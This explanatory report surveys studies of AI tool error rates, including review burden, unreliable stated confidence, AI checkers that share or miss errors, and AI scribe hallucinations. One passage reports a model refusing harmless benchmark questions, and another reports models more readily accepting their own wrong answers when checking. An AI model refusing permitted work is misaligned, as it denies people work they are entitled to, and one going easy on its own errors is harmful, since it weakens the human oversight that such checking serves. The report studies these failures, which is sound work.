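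### A production test for AI tools

An office would save the most time if it knew which text it could safely leave unread. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tried to measure how much text that is, using six tasks from regulated financial services. The table gives the average accuracy on each task.

| Task | What the tool had to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copy 12 defined facts from a fund document | 100% |
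| Screening | Compare the parties in a document with a list of 36 names | 98.3% |
| Reconciliation | Check a closing balance against 15 to 24 transactions and state any discrepancy | 79.9% |
| Categorisation | Classify a client under the EU's investment rules and state the criterion | 88.9% |
| Summary | Summarise a fund filing and attribute every important claim to a passage | 96.4% |
| Comparison | Compare fees and withdrawal terms across four filings | 88.1% |

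Ahuja ran every task on four models: a leading commercial one, a mid-range commercial one and two with openly available weights. Each model was tested in three setups. In the first, it just did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage and state its confidence for each element of its answer, such as a fee or a date, and to decline if the document didn't support an answer. In the third, it did all that, then reread its output against the source and corrected it. Six tasks, four models and three setups make 72 configurations. Ahuja ran each configuration three times, which produced 5,093 elements to score.

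Ahuja then assessed each configuration twice. To pass the demonstration test, it needed one run on one case with every element correct, which is roughly what managers see when a supplier shows them a new tool. The production test had four criteria:

- Accuracy: at least 99% of elements are correct across all cases and repeat runs.
- Reproducibility: the same input gives the same output every time.
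- Groundedness: at least 95% of the passages that the tool cites occur in the source document.
- Detectability: the tool's stated confidence separates right elements from wrong ones, with an AUC of at least 0.70.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen correct element higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the tool's confidence is no better than a coin toss at telling correct elements from wrong ones. At 0.70, the correct element would have the higher confidence about seven times in ten.

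Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed the demonstration and 32 passed the production test. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration, 22 failed on accuracy, 15 on detectability, eight on reproducibility and six on groundedness. Many failed on several criteria. Two failed on accuracy alone, while three were accurate enough but gave different answers to the same input, which nobody could have noticed in a single run.

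The reconciliation results show how a demonstration can mislead. One of the open models was right on 92.7% of elements overall but only 31.9% in reconciliation. It did about as well as chance when asked whether a balance was correct, and far worse when asked for the discrepancy. A supplier who asked only the yes-or-no question in a demonstration would have had a good chance of getting an impressive answer.

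The groundedness criterion is weaker than it sounds, because any passage that occurs in the document meets it, even one that, like many of KPMG's sources, doesn't support the claim. Ahuja scored the summaries the same way, so a summary could omit a fund's largest fee and still get full marks.

### How much a person still has to read

Ahuja's main measure is review burden, the share of output that a person must inspect to keep the remaining errors within a limit, which this study set at 1% of elements. For the benefits office, with 120,000 statements a month, a 1% limit would allow 1,200 wrong statements a month.

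The reviewer starts with the elements about which the tool is least confident and works upwards. Someone has to decide where she can stop. Ahuja set the cut-off in four steps:

1. Divide the cases, for which the right answers are already known, into two halves.
2. In one half, rank the elements by the tool's stated confidence.
3. Find the lowest cut-off that leaves errors in no more than 1% of elements, if the reviewer corrects everything below it.
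4. Apply the same cut-off to the other half. The share of elements below it is the review burden, and the errors above it show whether the 1% limit held.

The second half matters because an office has to choose its cut-off before it knows where next month's errors will be. A cut-off chosen with hindsight looks better than it is. Ahuja made that mistake in the first version of the calculation and corrected it before publishing the results.

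| Configuration | Accuracy | Review burden | 1% limit held | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Citations, confidence and self-check | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Ahuja concludes that asking a tool for citations and confidence roughly halves the reading, but that the self-check usually isn't worthwhile. The self-check more than doubled response time compared with the plain version and raised groundedness slightly, but it did not measurably improve accuracy.

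The 44% burden probably makes the self-check look better than it is. Ahuja also calculated the least a reviewer could have read if the cut-off had been chosen with full knowledge of the errors, which was 47% for the self-checking version. Nobody should need to read less without hindsight than with it, so the 44% suggests that some cut-offs let too many errors through. But Ahuja is harsh in calling this the only version that failed to hold the limit, because it held in only one fewer configuration than the version without a self-check.

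The 100% burden for the plain version is also debatable, because the reviewer could choose which elements to read at random. Ahuja reasons that a tool that states no confidence gives the reviewer no basis for skipping anything. But the plain version was wrong on 3.8% of elements, so reading a random 74% and correcting the errors would leave about 1% wrong on average. The version with citations and confidence made slightly more errors, so the reviewer would have to read about 81% at random. Using its confidence to choose what to read reduced that to 49%, a substantial saving but smaller than Ahuja's comparison implies. No version made a mistake on the extraction task, so the reviewer could have met the limit there without reading anything.

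A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes a perfect reviewer. The plain version held the 1% limit in every case only because Ahuja counted every inspected error as corrected. Suppose a tool gets 52 statements in 1,000 wrong. The caseworker reads the 490 least certain ones, which contain 43 of the errors, leaving nine in the statements she skips. If she catches every error she reads, the final error rate is 0.9%. If she catches 80%, she misses about nine more and the rate is 1.8%. Judging by the experiments on wrong advice, 80% may be too high for difficult judgements, although it could be too low for comparing a date with a file. An office should plant errors in its own letters to measure how many its reviewers catch.

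### A wrong answer key

*The Checking Problem* is a first measurement by one independent researcher. The cut-offs of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70 come from practical experience. Ahuja published them for others to dispute and does not claim that they are a standard. The comparisons between versions are based on small numbers. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents without the scanning faults and inconsistent drafting of real ones, so tools would probably do worse on real paperwork.

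Ahuja used synthetic documents so that the correct answers would be certain. A program chose the facts first and wrote each document around them, but one answer in the key was still wrong. In a categorisation case, the client's figures fell below every legal threshold, but the key listed them as meeting the thresholds. Two models lost marks for giving the right answer, and another looked perfect because its answer contained the same error.

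The study had several automatic checks, including a second program that recalculated all the statistics. They all passed because each one treated the key as correct. Ahuja found the error only after noticing an implausible result and investigating it. A program now recalculates each answer from the finished document where possible, but that doesn't help when the answer depends on legal judgement. The benefits office would face the same risk if it tested a tool on old cases, because it would count any mistakes its caseworkers had made as correct answers.

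### Whether stated confidence can guide a reviewer

Ahuja's results depend on the tool being less confident when it is wrong, and the evidence for this is fairly weak. The average AUC was 0.63 for the version with citations and confidence, and 0.65 with the self-check, both below the cut-off of 0.70. For summaries of real filings it was 0.52, barely better than chance.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, studied where stated confidence comes from. A language model calculates a probability for each possible answer before answering, and researchers with access to the model can read these probabilities. Zhang and colleagues asked 30 models to do ten tasks and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. In the eight tasks with a fixed set of answers, they compared each rating with the internal probability of the chosen answer.

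The average correlation for individual answers was 0.135, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The match was better when the researchers averaged over many answers, but a caseworker has to judge each letter individually. The gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was also larger for models trained to follow instructions, the kind that offices use. It averaged 29 percentage points, against 19 for versions without that training.

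One reason is that many models gave almost every answer a high score, and an office can't sort 10,000 letters by a score that is nearly always 9. Prompts that included approval or criticism could raise the scores without bringing them closer to the internal probabilities.

Stated confidence may still help find errors despite these results. The internal probability can also be wrong, so when the two measures disagree, stated confidence may be the better guide. Zhang and colleagues tested openly available models from three families, and commercial models may behave differently. They advise testing stated confidence on cases with known answers before basing any decision on it. Ahuja did this, and the limit held on new cases in 17 of 20 configurations.

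The benefits office could reasonably use the tool's confidence scores to decide which letters get a second look, if it repeated the test whenever the supplier changed the model. It would be unwise to skip checking the appeal deadline in a letter because the tool scored it highly. The scores also can't help with omissions, because if the tool leaves out a hardship payment, the letter has no statement about it to score.

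### AI systems as checkers

If people are slow and miss errors, a second AI system could do some of the checking. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that documents will come with a checklist of properties that AI systems have confirmed, such as accurate citations in a legal memo. Mathematicians already use the program Lean to check AI-written proofs, and programmers use automatic tests to check code. Cunningham thinks that language models may turn out to be better at checking work than at writing it. If so, readers would need to rely less on a writer's reputation, which would help people without credentials.

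AI checkers can find many errors for very little money. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of them at a cost of about 30 cents a paper. The worst, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. All the systems together found 93. The models were from the first half of 2026, and developers have upgraded them since.

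All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the researchers' statement that they had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. Human reviewers also struggle to spot omissions, so adding an AI checker may do little to help the housing association whose summary left out the smell of gas. A checker would be more likely to catch that omission if it had the recording as well as the summary, but Litvak cites earlier research in which models were bad at spotting deletions even when they had both versions of a document.

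How many errors are caught depends heavily on the checker, which is one reason measured error rates vary. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which used papers on astrophysics and machine learning, the strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of subtle planted errors, while the weakest found less than 5% of even the blatant ones. An office that knows only that an AI system checked a letter therefore has very little evidence that the letter is free of errors.

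The share of false alarms also varies between checkers. The checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found 60% of the errors that researchers had planted. It also reported 316 mistakes in published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%). But in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), only 45% to 51% of the claims that a checker marked as hallucinations were hallucinations. The rest included the checker's own mistakes and differences between versions of the guidelines.

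A caseworker could tolerate a checker whose flags are wrong half the time. If it flagged 140 of 120,000 statements and half of those were fine, she would waste an hour or two. The errors it missed would do more harm, because nobody would look at those statements again.

### Errors that the writer and the checker share

An AI checker is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the system that wrote the text. Models seem to be worse at catching their own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own.

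Using a different model is the obvious remedy, but it may help less than people expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied what happens when two models judge the same claims. They call it false agreement when both accept a false one. Its rate among false claims is:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors were unrelated, five false claims in 1,000 would get past both. In the worst case, the first would also accept every false claim the second accepts, and 50 would get past both.

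Gorbett and colleagues conclude that choosing a checker from a different model family does little to reduce shared errors. Across 15 openly available models, one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity gave an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the number of statements that get past both checkers from about 29 to 22. Halving the first checker's error rate to 5% would reduce the number to about 20, even with both checkers from the same family. In the tests, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with another method it was slightly higher across families.

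They also found a way to expose some of these errors without knowing the right answers. An office could ask two checkers to judge separately the statements "the deadline falls after 10 March" and "the deadline falls on or before 10 March". If both checkers accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake, because one statement is false. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the test can't detect their mistake.

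Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reports a more hopeful result from an experiment that planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two models.

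Other studies disagree about how much AI judges' errors overlap. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models checked whether work met a list of requirements, and on average their sets of mistakes overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge made errors in the same places, even when they came from different companies. Unclear requirements could explain some of that overlap, since every judge might read the same vague instruction too literally. Either way, an office has to measure how often two checkers both miss the same planted error, rather than assume they are independent because they have different names.

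AI checkers may also help direct a person's attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which aid helped, because these physicians received both. A green light on a case that all three models got wrong would presumably have made the physicians' reasoning worse.

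## Why measured error rates disagree

Researchers can easily count planted errors because they know where they put them. In ordinary AI-written text, someone has to find the errors and decide which ones matter, so two careful teams can report very different error rates for the same tool. The clearest evidence comes from AI scribes, which turn a medical consultation into a draft clinical note for a clinician to correct and sign.

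### Three scribes and 142 consultations

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. In 57, real British clinicians talked to actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated American visits, and Fox and colleagues wrote the other 40. The scribes produced 565 notes, more than three per consultation, because one scribe wrote each note in two formats.

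AI models did most of the error-finding, in four steps:

1. One model went through every note 12 times, usually looking for one kind of failure at a time, and proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. It dropped those it considered unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Two models from different companies compared each remaining item with the full note and transcript, and tried to refute it.
4. If those two disagreed, a third model decided.

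This process upheld 618 findings. Many were duplicates, and the researchers estimate about 265 distinct errors. Duplicates don't affect the main result, which is that 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) contained at least one error.

Some of the errors were serious. Two of the scribes described physical examinations that supposedly took place during telephone calls. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and a scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. When another patient's name was inaudible, a scribe called them "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

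The 31.3% depends partly on the test material. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which might have supplied the correct name and sex. Without the invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%. The overall figure also depends on the mix of consultations, since the rate was 43.4% for the British recordings but only 13.5% for a small set of scenarios that one author wrote without knowing what errors the others had tried to provoke.

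### How one instruction changed the count

Fox and colleagues then measured how much the result depended on their own standard. They had the stricter of the two reviewing models rejudge all 1,295 possible errors in 115 of the notes. Its original instruction was to refute a possible error if that was "at all defensible" and to reject it if uncertain. The new instruction was to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, the evidence and the settings stayed the same.

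| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter model | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient model | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes had an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on the instruction. Switching models while keeping the strict instruction doubled the share of notes with an error. Combining the two models gave about the same result as using the stricter one alone.

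The lenient review upheld everything the strict panel had upheld and 889 more items, so the two standards differed mainly over which faults should count. The best example is text under the wrong heading, where the strict panel upheld 4.3% of complaints and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. This is presumably because a true statement in the wrong place is easy to defend, even though most people would still move it.

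A benefits office would face the same choice. If a letter tells a claimant that her payments will start "soon" and the start date in the file is 1 May, two reviewers could read the file correctly and still disagree, because one accepts "soon" as accurate and the other wants the date.

Fox and colleagues cite two studies by scribe companies that found similar effects. In one, the share of notes with a problem fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers accepted reasonable clinical inferences as supported. In the other, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

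Alleged errors were also more likely to meet the strict standard if a reviewer could settle them by looking at the text. Under that standard, the panel upheld 32.2% of the alleged wrong doses and measurements but only 6.1% of the alleged omissions, since a reviewer has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The researchers examined 40 rejected omissions and found that the panel had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. That rule is defensible, but a nurse who looks for allergies only in the allergy section could miss one recorded in another section.

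This partly explains why omissions made up 23.1% of the errors here and between 54% and 86% in studies with human reviewers. AI reviewers may also be bad at noticing omissions. In a companion study by the same team, AI reviewers could usually tell a clean note from one with added or altered content, but did little better than chance when a fact was missing.

### The clinicians' blind checks

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. A physician who was also an author agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. These samples are small, and the first result is statistically compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 77%.

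The samples also included 13 items that the panel had rated important but rejected. The clinicians thought all 13 were errors, which suggests that the strict count is too low. But the physician author, who separately reviewed ten rejected omissions, abstained on two and did not think the panel had been wrong about any of the other eight.

Across the two main checks, the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 alleged errors they saw. Perhaps nearly all of them were real errors, or perhaps clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them an alleged error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations. Including a few invented errors would have helped, because a clinician who accepted those would be agreeing too easily.

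The researchers sell tools for evaluating AI, so they benefit if buyers worry about error rates. But they have published their instructions, verdicts and software, so anyone with accounts for the scribes can repeat the test. They advise buyers to ask a supplier both what its error rate is and how it measured it. NHS England already requires health organisations to obtain a supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but according to Fox and colleagues it provides no standard for measuring that rate.

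### Other studies of scribes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, that asked physicians to judge the notes from their own visits. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteers used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. They reported omissions in 18% of those, hallucinations in 11.5%, and material from the conversation that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%.

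A hospital could accurately quote an error rate of either 32% or 5.3% from the pilot, depending on which errors it counted. About 32% of the notes had at least one problem, almost exactly the rate in *One note in three*. Taylor instead emphasises that 94.7% had no significant errors, meaning errors that a physician rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for potential harm.

The match at about 32% is probably a coincidence, because the methods have so little in common. The physicians usually worked from memory, about four hours after the visit, and typically spent 38 seconds on the form. They would have missed an omission if they had forgotten the fact too. But they knew what they had wanted the note to include, which a transcript doesn't always show.

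Simulations have produced higher rates. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025), medical residents and researchers read 11 scripts aloud to two commercial scribes. The residents then found 127 errors in the notes, with at least one in 31 of the 44 (70%). Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Both products were tested the same way, so the products themselves probably differ, and not all disagreement between studies comes from the method.

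None of these studies shows whether AI notes are worse than clinicians' notes. A vendor's study cited by Fox and colleagues reported hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. Either physicians often invent details, or the reviewers defined hallucination broadly. In both cases, the AI rate would look much worse without the physicians' rate for comparison.

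In a larger comparison, researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, gave recordings of five standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty people scored the notes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The raters scored quality, so the study provides no error rate to compare with the others.

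The table also includes two 2025 studies that Fox and colleagues cite, by Anderson and by Asgari and their respective colleagues.

| Study | What it counted | Unit | Result | Who judged | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Errors upheld by a strict panel | Note | 31.3% of 565 | AI models; two clinicians checked samples | Transcript |
| Taylor | Omissions | Note | 18% of 356 | Physicians who held the visits | Their memory of the visit |
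| Taylor | Errors with a risk of serious harm | Note | 5.3% of 356 | The same physicians | Their memory and clinical judgement |
| Biro | Any error | Note | 70% of 44 | Residents; two researchers classified the errors | Scripted conversation |
| Anderson and colleagues | Omissions | Error | 76.3% of errors | Human reviewers | List of what each case required |
| Asgari and colleagues | Hallucinations | Sentence | 1.47% of 12,999 | 50 doctors | Consultation transcript |
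| Veterans Health Administration | Quality on ten aspects | Score per note | Human notes higher in all five cases | 30 blinded raters | Quality form |

The scribe figures in the results column are shares of different things: 1.47% of sentences, 31.3% of notes and 76.3% of errors. The last figure doesn't show how often scribes make errors, because it would stay the same if a scribe made ten times as many errors of every kind.

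### The PDQI-9 quality form

The Veterans Health Administration's raters used a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9. The original form scores notes on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and concision. According to Fierce Healthcare's *researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality playbook*, researchers at Suki, a company that sells AI scribes, argue that the form is badly suited to AI-written notes because it rewards general quality and can miss a specific error, such as an invented dose. A neat, concise note might score well even if it contained an error that could seriously harm the patient.

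Suki's researchers tested the form on 84 pairs of notes from four medical specialties. Reviewers disagreed about what counted as a hallucination and scored accuracy unreliably. Suki has an obvious interest in this conclusion, because low scores on the form hurt sales of AI scribes. The company works with more than 400 health systems and is exploring its own replacement for the form.

But independent evidence supports part of the criticism. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which raters scored 220 emergency department notes twice with the PDQI-9, and the scores barely correlated (0.07). That study predates today's AI scribes, so the problem isn't confined to them.

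The criticism weakens the Veterans Health Administration's main finding less. If raters disagreed at random, human and AI notes would tend to get similar average scores, but the human notes scored higher every time. A shared preference for the way clinicians write could explain that result even if both sets of notes were equally accurate. To test this, the researchers would need to count specific errors in both sets.

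### From wrong statements to wrong letters

An office can calculate how far a change of unit alone moves an error rate. Suppose each of the 12 statements in a benefits letter has a 99.5% chance of being right, and errors are independent, meaning that one wrong statement makes no other more or less likely. The share of letters with at least one error is:

1 − 0.995¹² ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%

The supplier can truthfully advertise that 0.5% of statements are wrong, while the manager who handles complaints finds errors in nearly 6% of letters. In a month with 10,000 letters containing 120,000 statements, about 600 statements would be wrong, and about 584 letters would contain at least one of them. For 99% of letters to be free of errors, about 99.92% of statements would need to be right.

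Errors are often not independent. If the tool opened the wrong claimant's file, it might get all 12 statements in that letter wrong. The 600 errors could then be concentrated in just 50 letters, or 0.5% of the total. If no letter had more than one error, 600 letters (6%) would be wrong. Accuracy per statement is the same in both cases.

The errors in Biro were not independent. If the 127 errors had fallen on the 44 notes at random, about 42 notes would have had at least one, but only 31 did. The formula would have overstated the number of faulty notes and understated how many errors the faulty ones contained.

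Error rates per note also depend on length. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences. If those errors were independent, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one, as would about 45% of 40-sentence notes. A scribe that writes longer notes could therefore look worse per note even if each of its sentences is just as reliable. An institution needs the rate per statement to help estimate how much checking a batch needs, and the rate per letter to see how many claimants could receive something false.

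### Right once or right every time

Most tests of AI models report the share of questions answered correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also measured how often models were right repeatedly. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill with small changes. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

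The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure.

If a model had an independent 3% chance of failing on each try, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their failures were concentrated on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

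Failing one question said little about whether a model would fail similar ones. Kelly and colleagues calculated that the result for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon would be 77.4% if failures on the four questions were unrelated, and the actual result was 80.5%. An office that tested its drafting tool a hundred times on one claimant's file would learn how consistent the tool was on that file, but little about how it would handle the next claimant's. It would do better to test many files and repeat some of them.

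The stricter measure also widens small differences. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right. Part of that gap comes from Claude's refusals to answer, which the researchers counted as failures because the questions were harmless. Without that penalty, Claude would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%. An office might prefer a refusal to a wrong deadline, and could reasonably count the two separately.

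These percentages don't predict errors in letters, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. A tool that drafts thousands of letters also has to be right repeatedly, which a supplier's single-try score doesn't measure.

### Which version of a tool the test measured

Tests of the same model can give different results because users can often choose how much reasoning it does before it answers. When Kelly and colleagues lowered that setting for Gemini 4 Carbon, its score on the stricter measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. An office that bought the tool because of the first figure and then chose the lower, cheaper setting would be relying on a score measured at a different setting from the one it uses.

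Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI systems that answer voters' questions. Its founder reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) mentions that Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

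Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR).

Anthropic's objection was reasonable, because most voters use the web interface or an app. The nonprofit responded in the right way, and publishing both sets of results side by side would let others judge how comparable they are. But the developer interface may be more relevant to an institution. A benefits office that connects its own software to Claude through that interface needs to know how Claude behaves there, with the office's instructions and whatever safeguards are active.

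Even without that dispute, the test produced several error rates. Only 5.9% of the answers about how to vote could have misled someone, for example into missing a deadline. Across all questions, including those about candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error.

An earlier test found far more errors. In May, Forum AI reported at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI tested four chatbots, including Grok, which was not in the later test. The questions and dates also differed, and perhaps the standards did too, so the two results can't show whether chatbots improved between May and October.

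### Agreement with a larger model

Some researchers want to estimate reliability without knowing the right answers at all. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, score a small "student" model by how closely it resembles a larger "expert" model. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Both models respond to the same prompt. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words.
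2. A token from the student counts as correct if the expert has the same token in the same position. Anything the student writes after the point where the expert stopped counts as wrong.
3. A program called a calibrator learns to predict from the student's internal state how likely each of its tokens is to match.
4. The researchers combine these predictions with ordinary measures of the model's confidence into 15 numbers for each response. They then train a classifier to predict from those numbers whether the response is right.

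Once the training is done, the method no longer needs the expert, which makes it cheap to run.

The calibrator measures typicality, meaning how much the student's text looks like what the expert would have written. This is not the same as truth. If the student writes "4 March" and the expert writes "March 4", their tokens don't match, although the date is the same. If both write "14 March" when the deadline is 4 March, the tokens match, but the claimant still misses her appeal. Ermilova and colleagues recognise this and write that the expert "is not treated as an oracle".

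Correctness has to be judged at the last step, when someone labels whole responses as right or wrong to train the classifier. In one experiment, the student wrote programs in a language with only eight symbols, and the researchers tested correctness directly by running each program to see whether it worked. For medical questions, another AI model labeled the responses, so the classifier learned to predict that model's labels.

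Two AI judges labelled the same 6,845 mathematics answers. The one that compared them with the expert's solutions marked 94% as correct, while the one that did not use those solutions marked 50% as correct. A classifier trained on bad labels could look accurate while learning the wrong thing, much as a wrong answer key passed every automatic check in Ahuja's study.

The researchers measured the classifiers' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on right and wrong answers, so guessing scores 50%. With all 15 numbers, the simpler of the two types scored 78% on the programs and between 66% and 84% on the medical questions, depending on the student model. On a new batch of mathematics problems, it scored 52% with one set of labels and 50% with the other. Ermilova and colleagues blame a mismatch between the two batches, which is plausible, but an office's letters also change from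 month to month.

This score, like a tool's stated confidence, could help a caseworker choose which letters to read first, but it couldn't replace checking the deadline, especially in an unusual case. Suppose the normal appeal period is a month, but the office has given one claimant an extra two weeks because she was in hospital. An expert model without information about the extension would rate the usual date as more typical, and a caseworker could only tell that the date is wrong by checking the claimant's file.

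## How to calculate and prove an acceptable error rate

An office that knows how often its AI-drafted letters are wrong can calculate whether checking them is worth the cost. Proving that a tool is accurate enough to use without checking is harder, and can require testing it on more letters than the benefits office sends in a month.

### When checking pays

Let p be the chance that a letter is wrong, q the share of wrong letters that a reviewer catches and corrects, L the loss from an uncaught error, and c the cost of reviewing one letter. If the office sends a letter unreviewed, its expected loss is pL. If a caseworker reviews it first, the office pays c and still loses L if the letter is wrong and she misses the error, which has probability p(1 − q). Review is therefore cheaper when:

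c + p(1 − q)L < pL, or p > c/(qL)

Suppose reviewing a letter costs £4 and catches 80% of errors. If an uncaught error costs £500, the office should review its letters when more than 4/(0.8 × 500), or 1%, of them are wrong. If an uncaught error costs £20,000, perhaps because a family loses its home, the cut-off falls to 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

The table shows a month of 10,000 letters when 2% are wrong and each uncaught error costs £500.

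| | No review | Every letter reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | £0 | £40,000 |
| Wrong letters sent | 200 | 40 |
| Loss from wrong letters | £100,000 | £20,000 |
| Total | £100,000 | £60,000 |

Review saves £40,000, but 40 claimants still get a wrong letter. The rule justifies paying for review, but it doesn't establish that those 40 errors are acceptable.

The value of q should include only errors that get fixed. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), which compares ways of choosing AI answers for review, counts a repair only under rules set in advance.

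Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, and warns that reviewers can introduce errors. If a reviewer introduces errors into a share s of the correct letters, the cut-off becomes (c/L + s)/(q + s). For a caseworker who does this to one correct letter in 200, the cut-off rises from 1% to about 1.6% when an error costs £500, and from 0.025% to about 0.65% when an error costs £20,000. If fewer than about 0.6% of the drafts were wrong, she would add more errors than she removed.

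The basic rule treats every letter alike, so the office should review all of them or none. The statistician W. E. Deming derived a similar rule for manufacturers, who should inspect either every part or none if the process is stable and continuously monitored. In 1985 Papadakis, a quality supervisor, compared Deming's rule with manufacturing practice and found that practice followed it in the cases he examined. In several of those cases, the process never became good enough for inspection to stop.

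A caseworker can also choose how long to spend checking each letter. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which she is less likely to find an error with each extra minute. In one example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if she misses it. Checking is worthwhile if more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts are wrong. If the tool's error rate is above that, and she knows the true rate and checks for the best length of time, about 0.85% of the drafts she passes as correct will still contain an error, whether the tool gets 2% wrong or 20%. A better tool saves her time, but her finished work becomes more accurate only once the tool's error rate falls below 0.85%.

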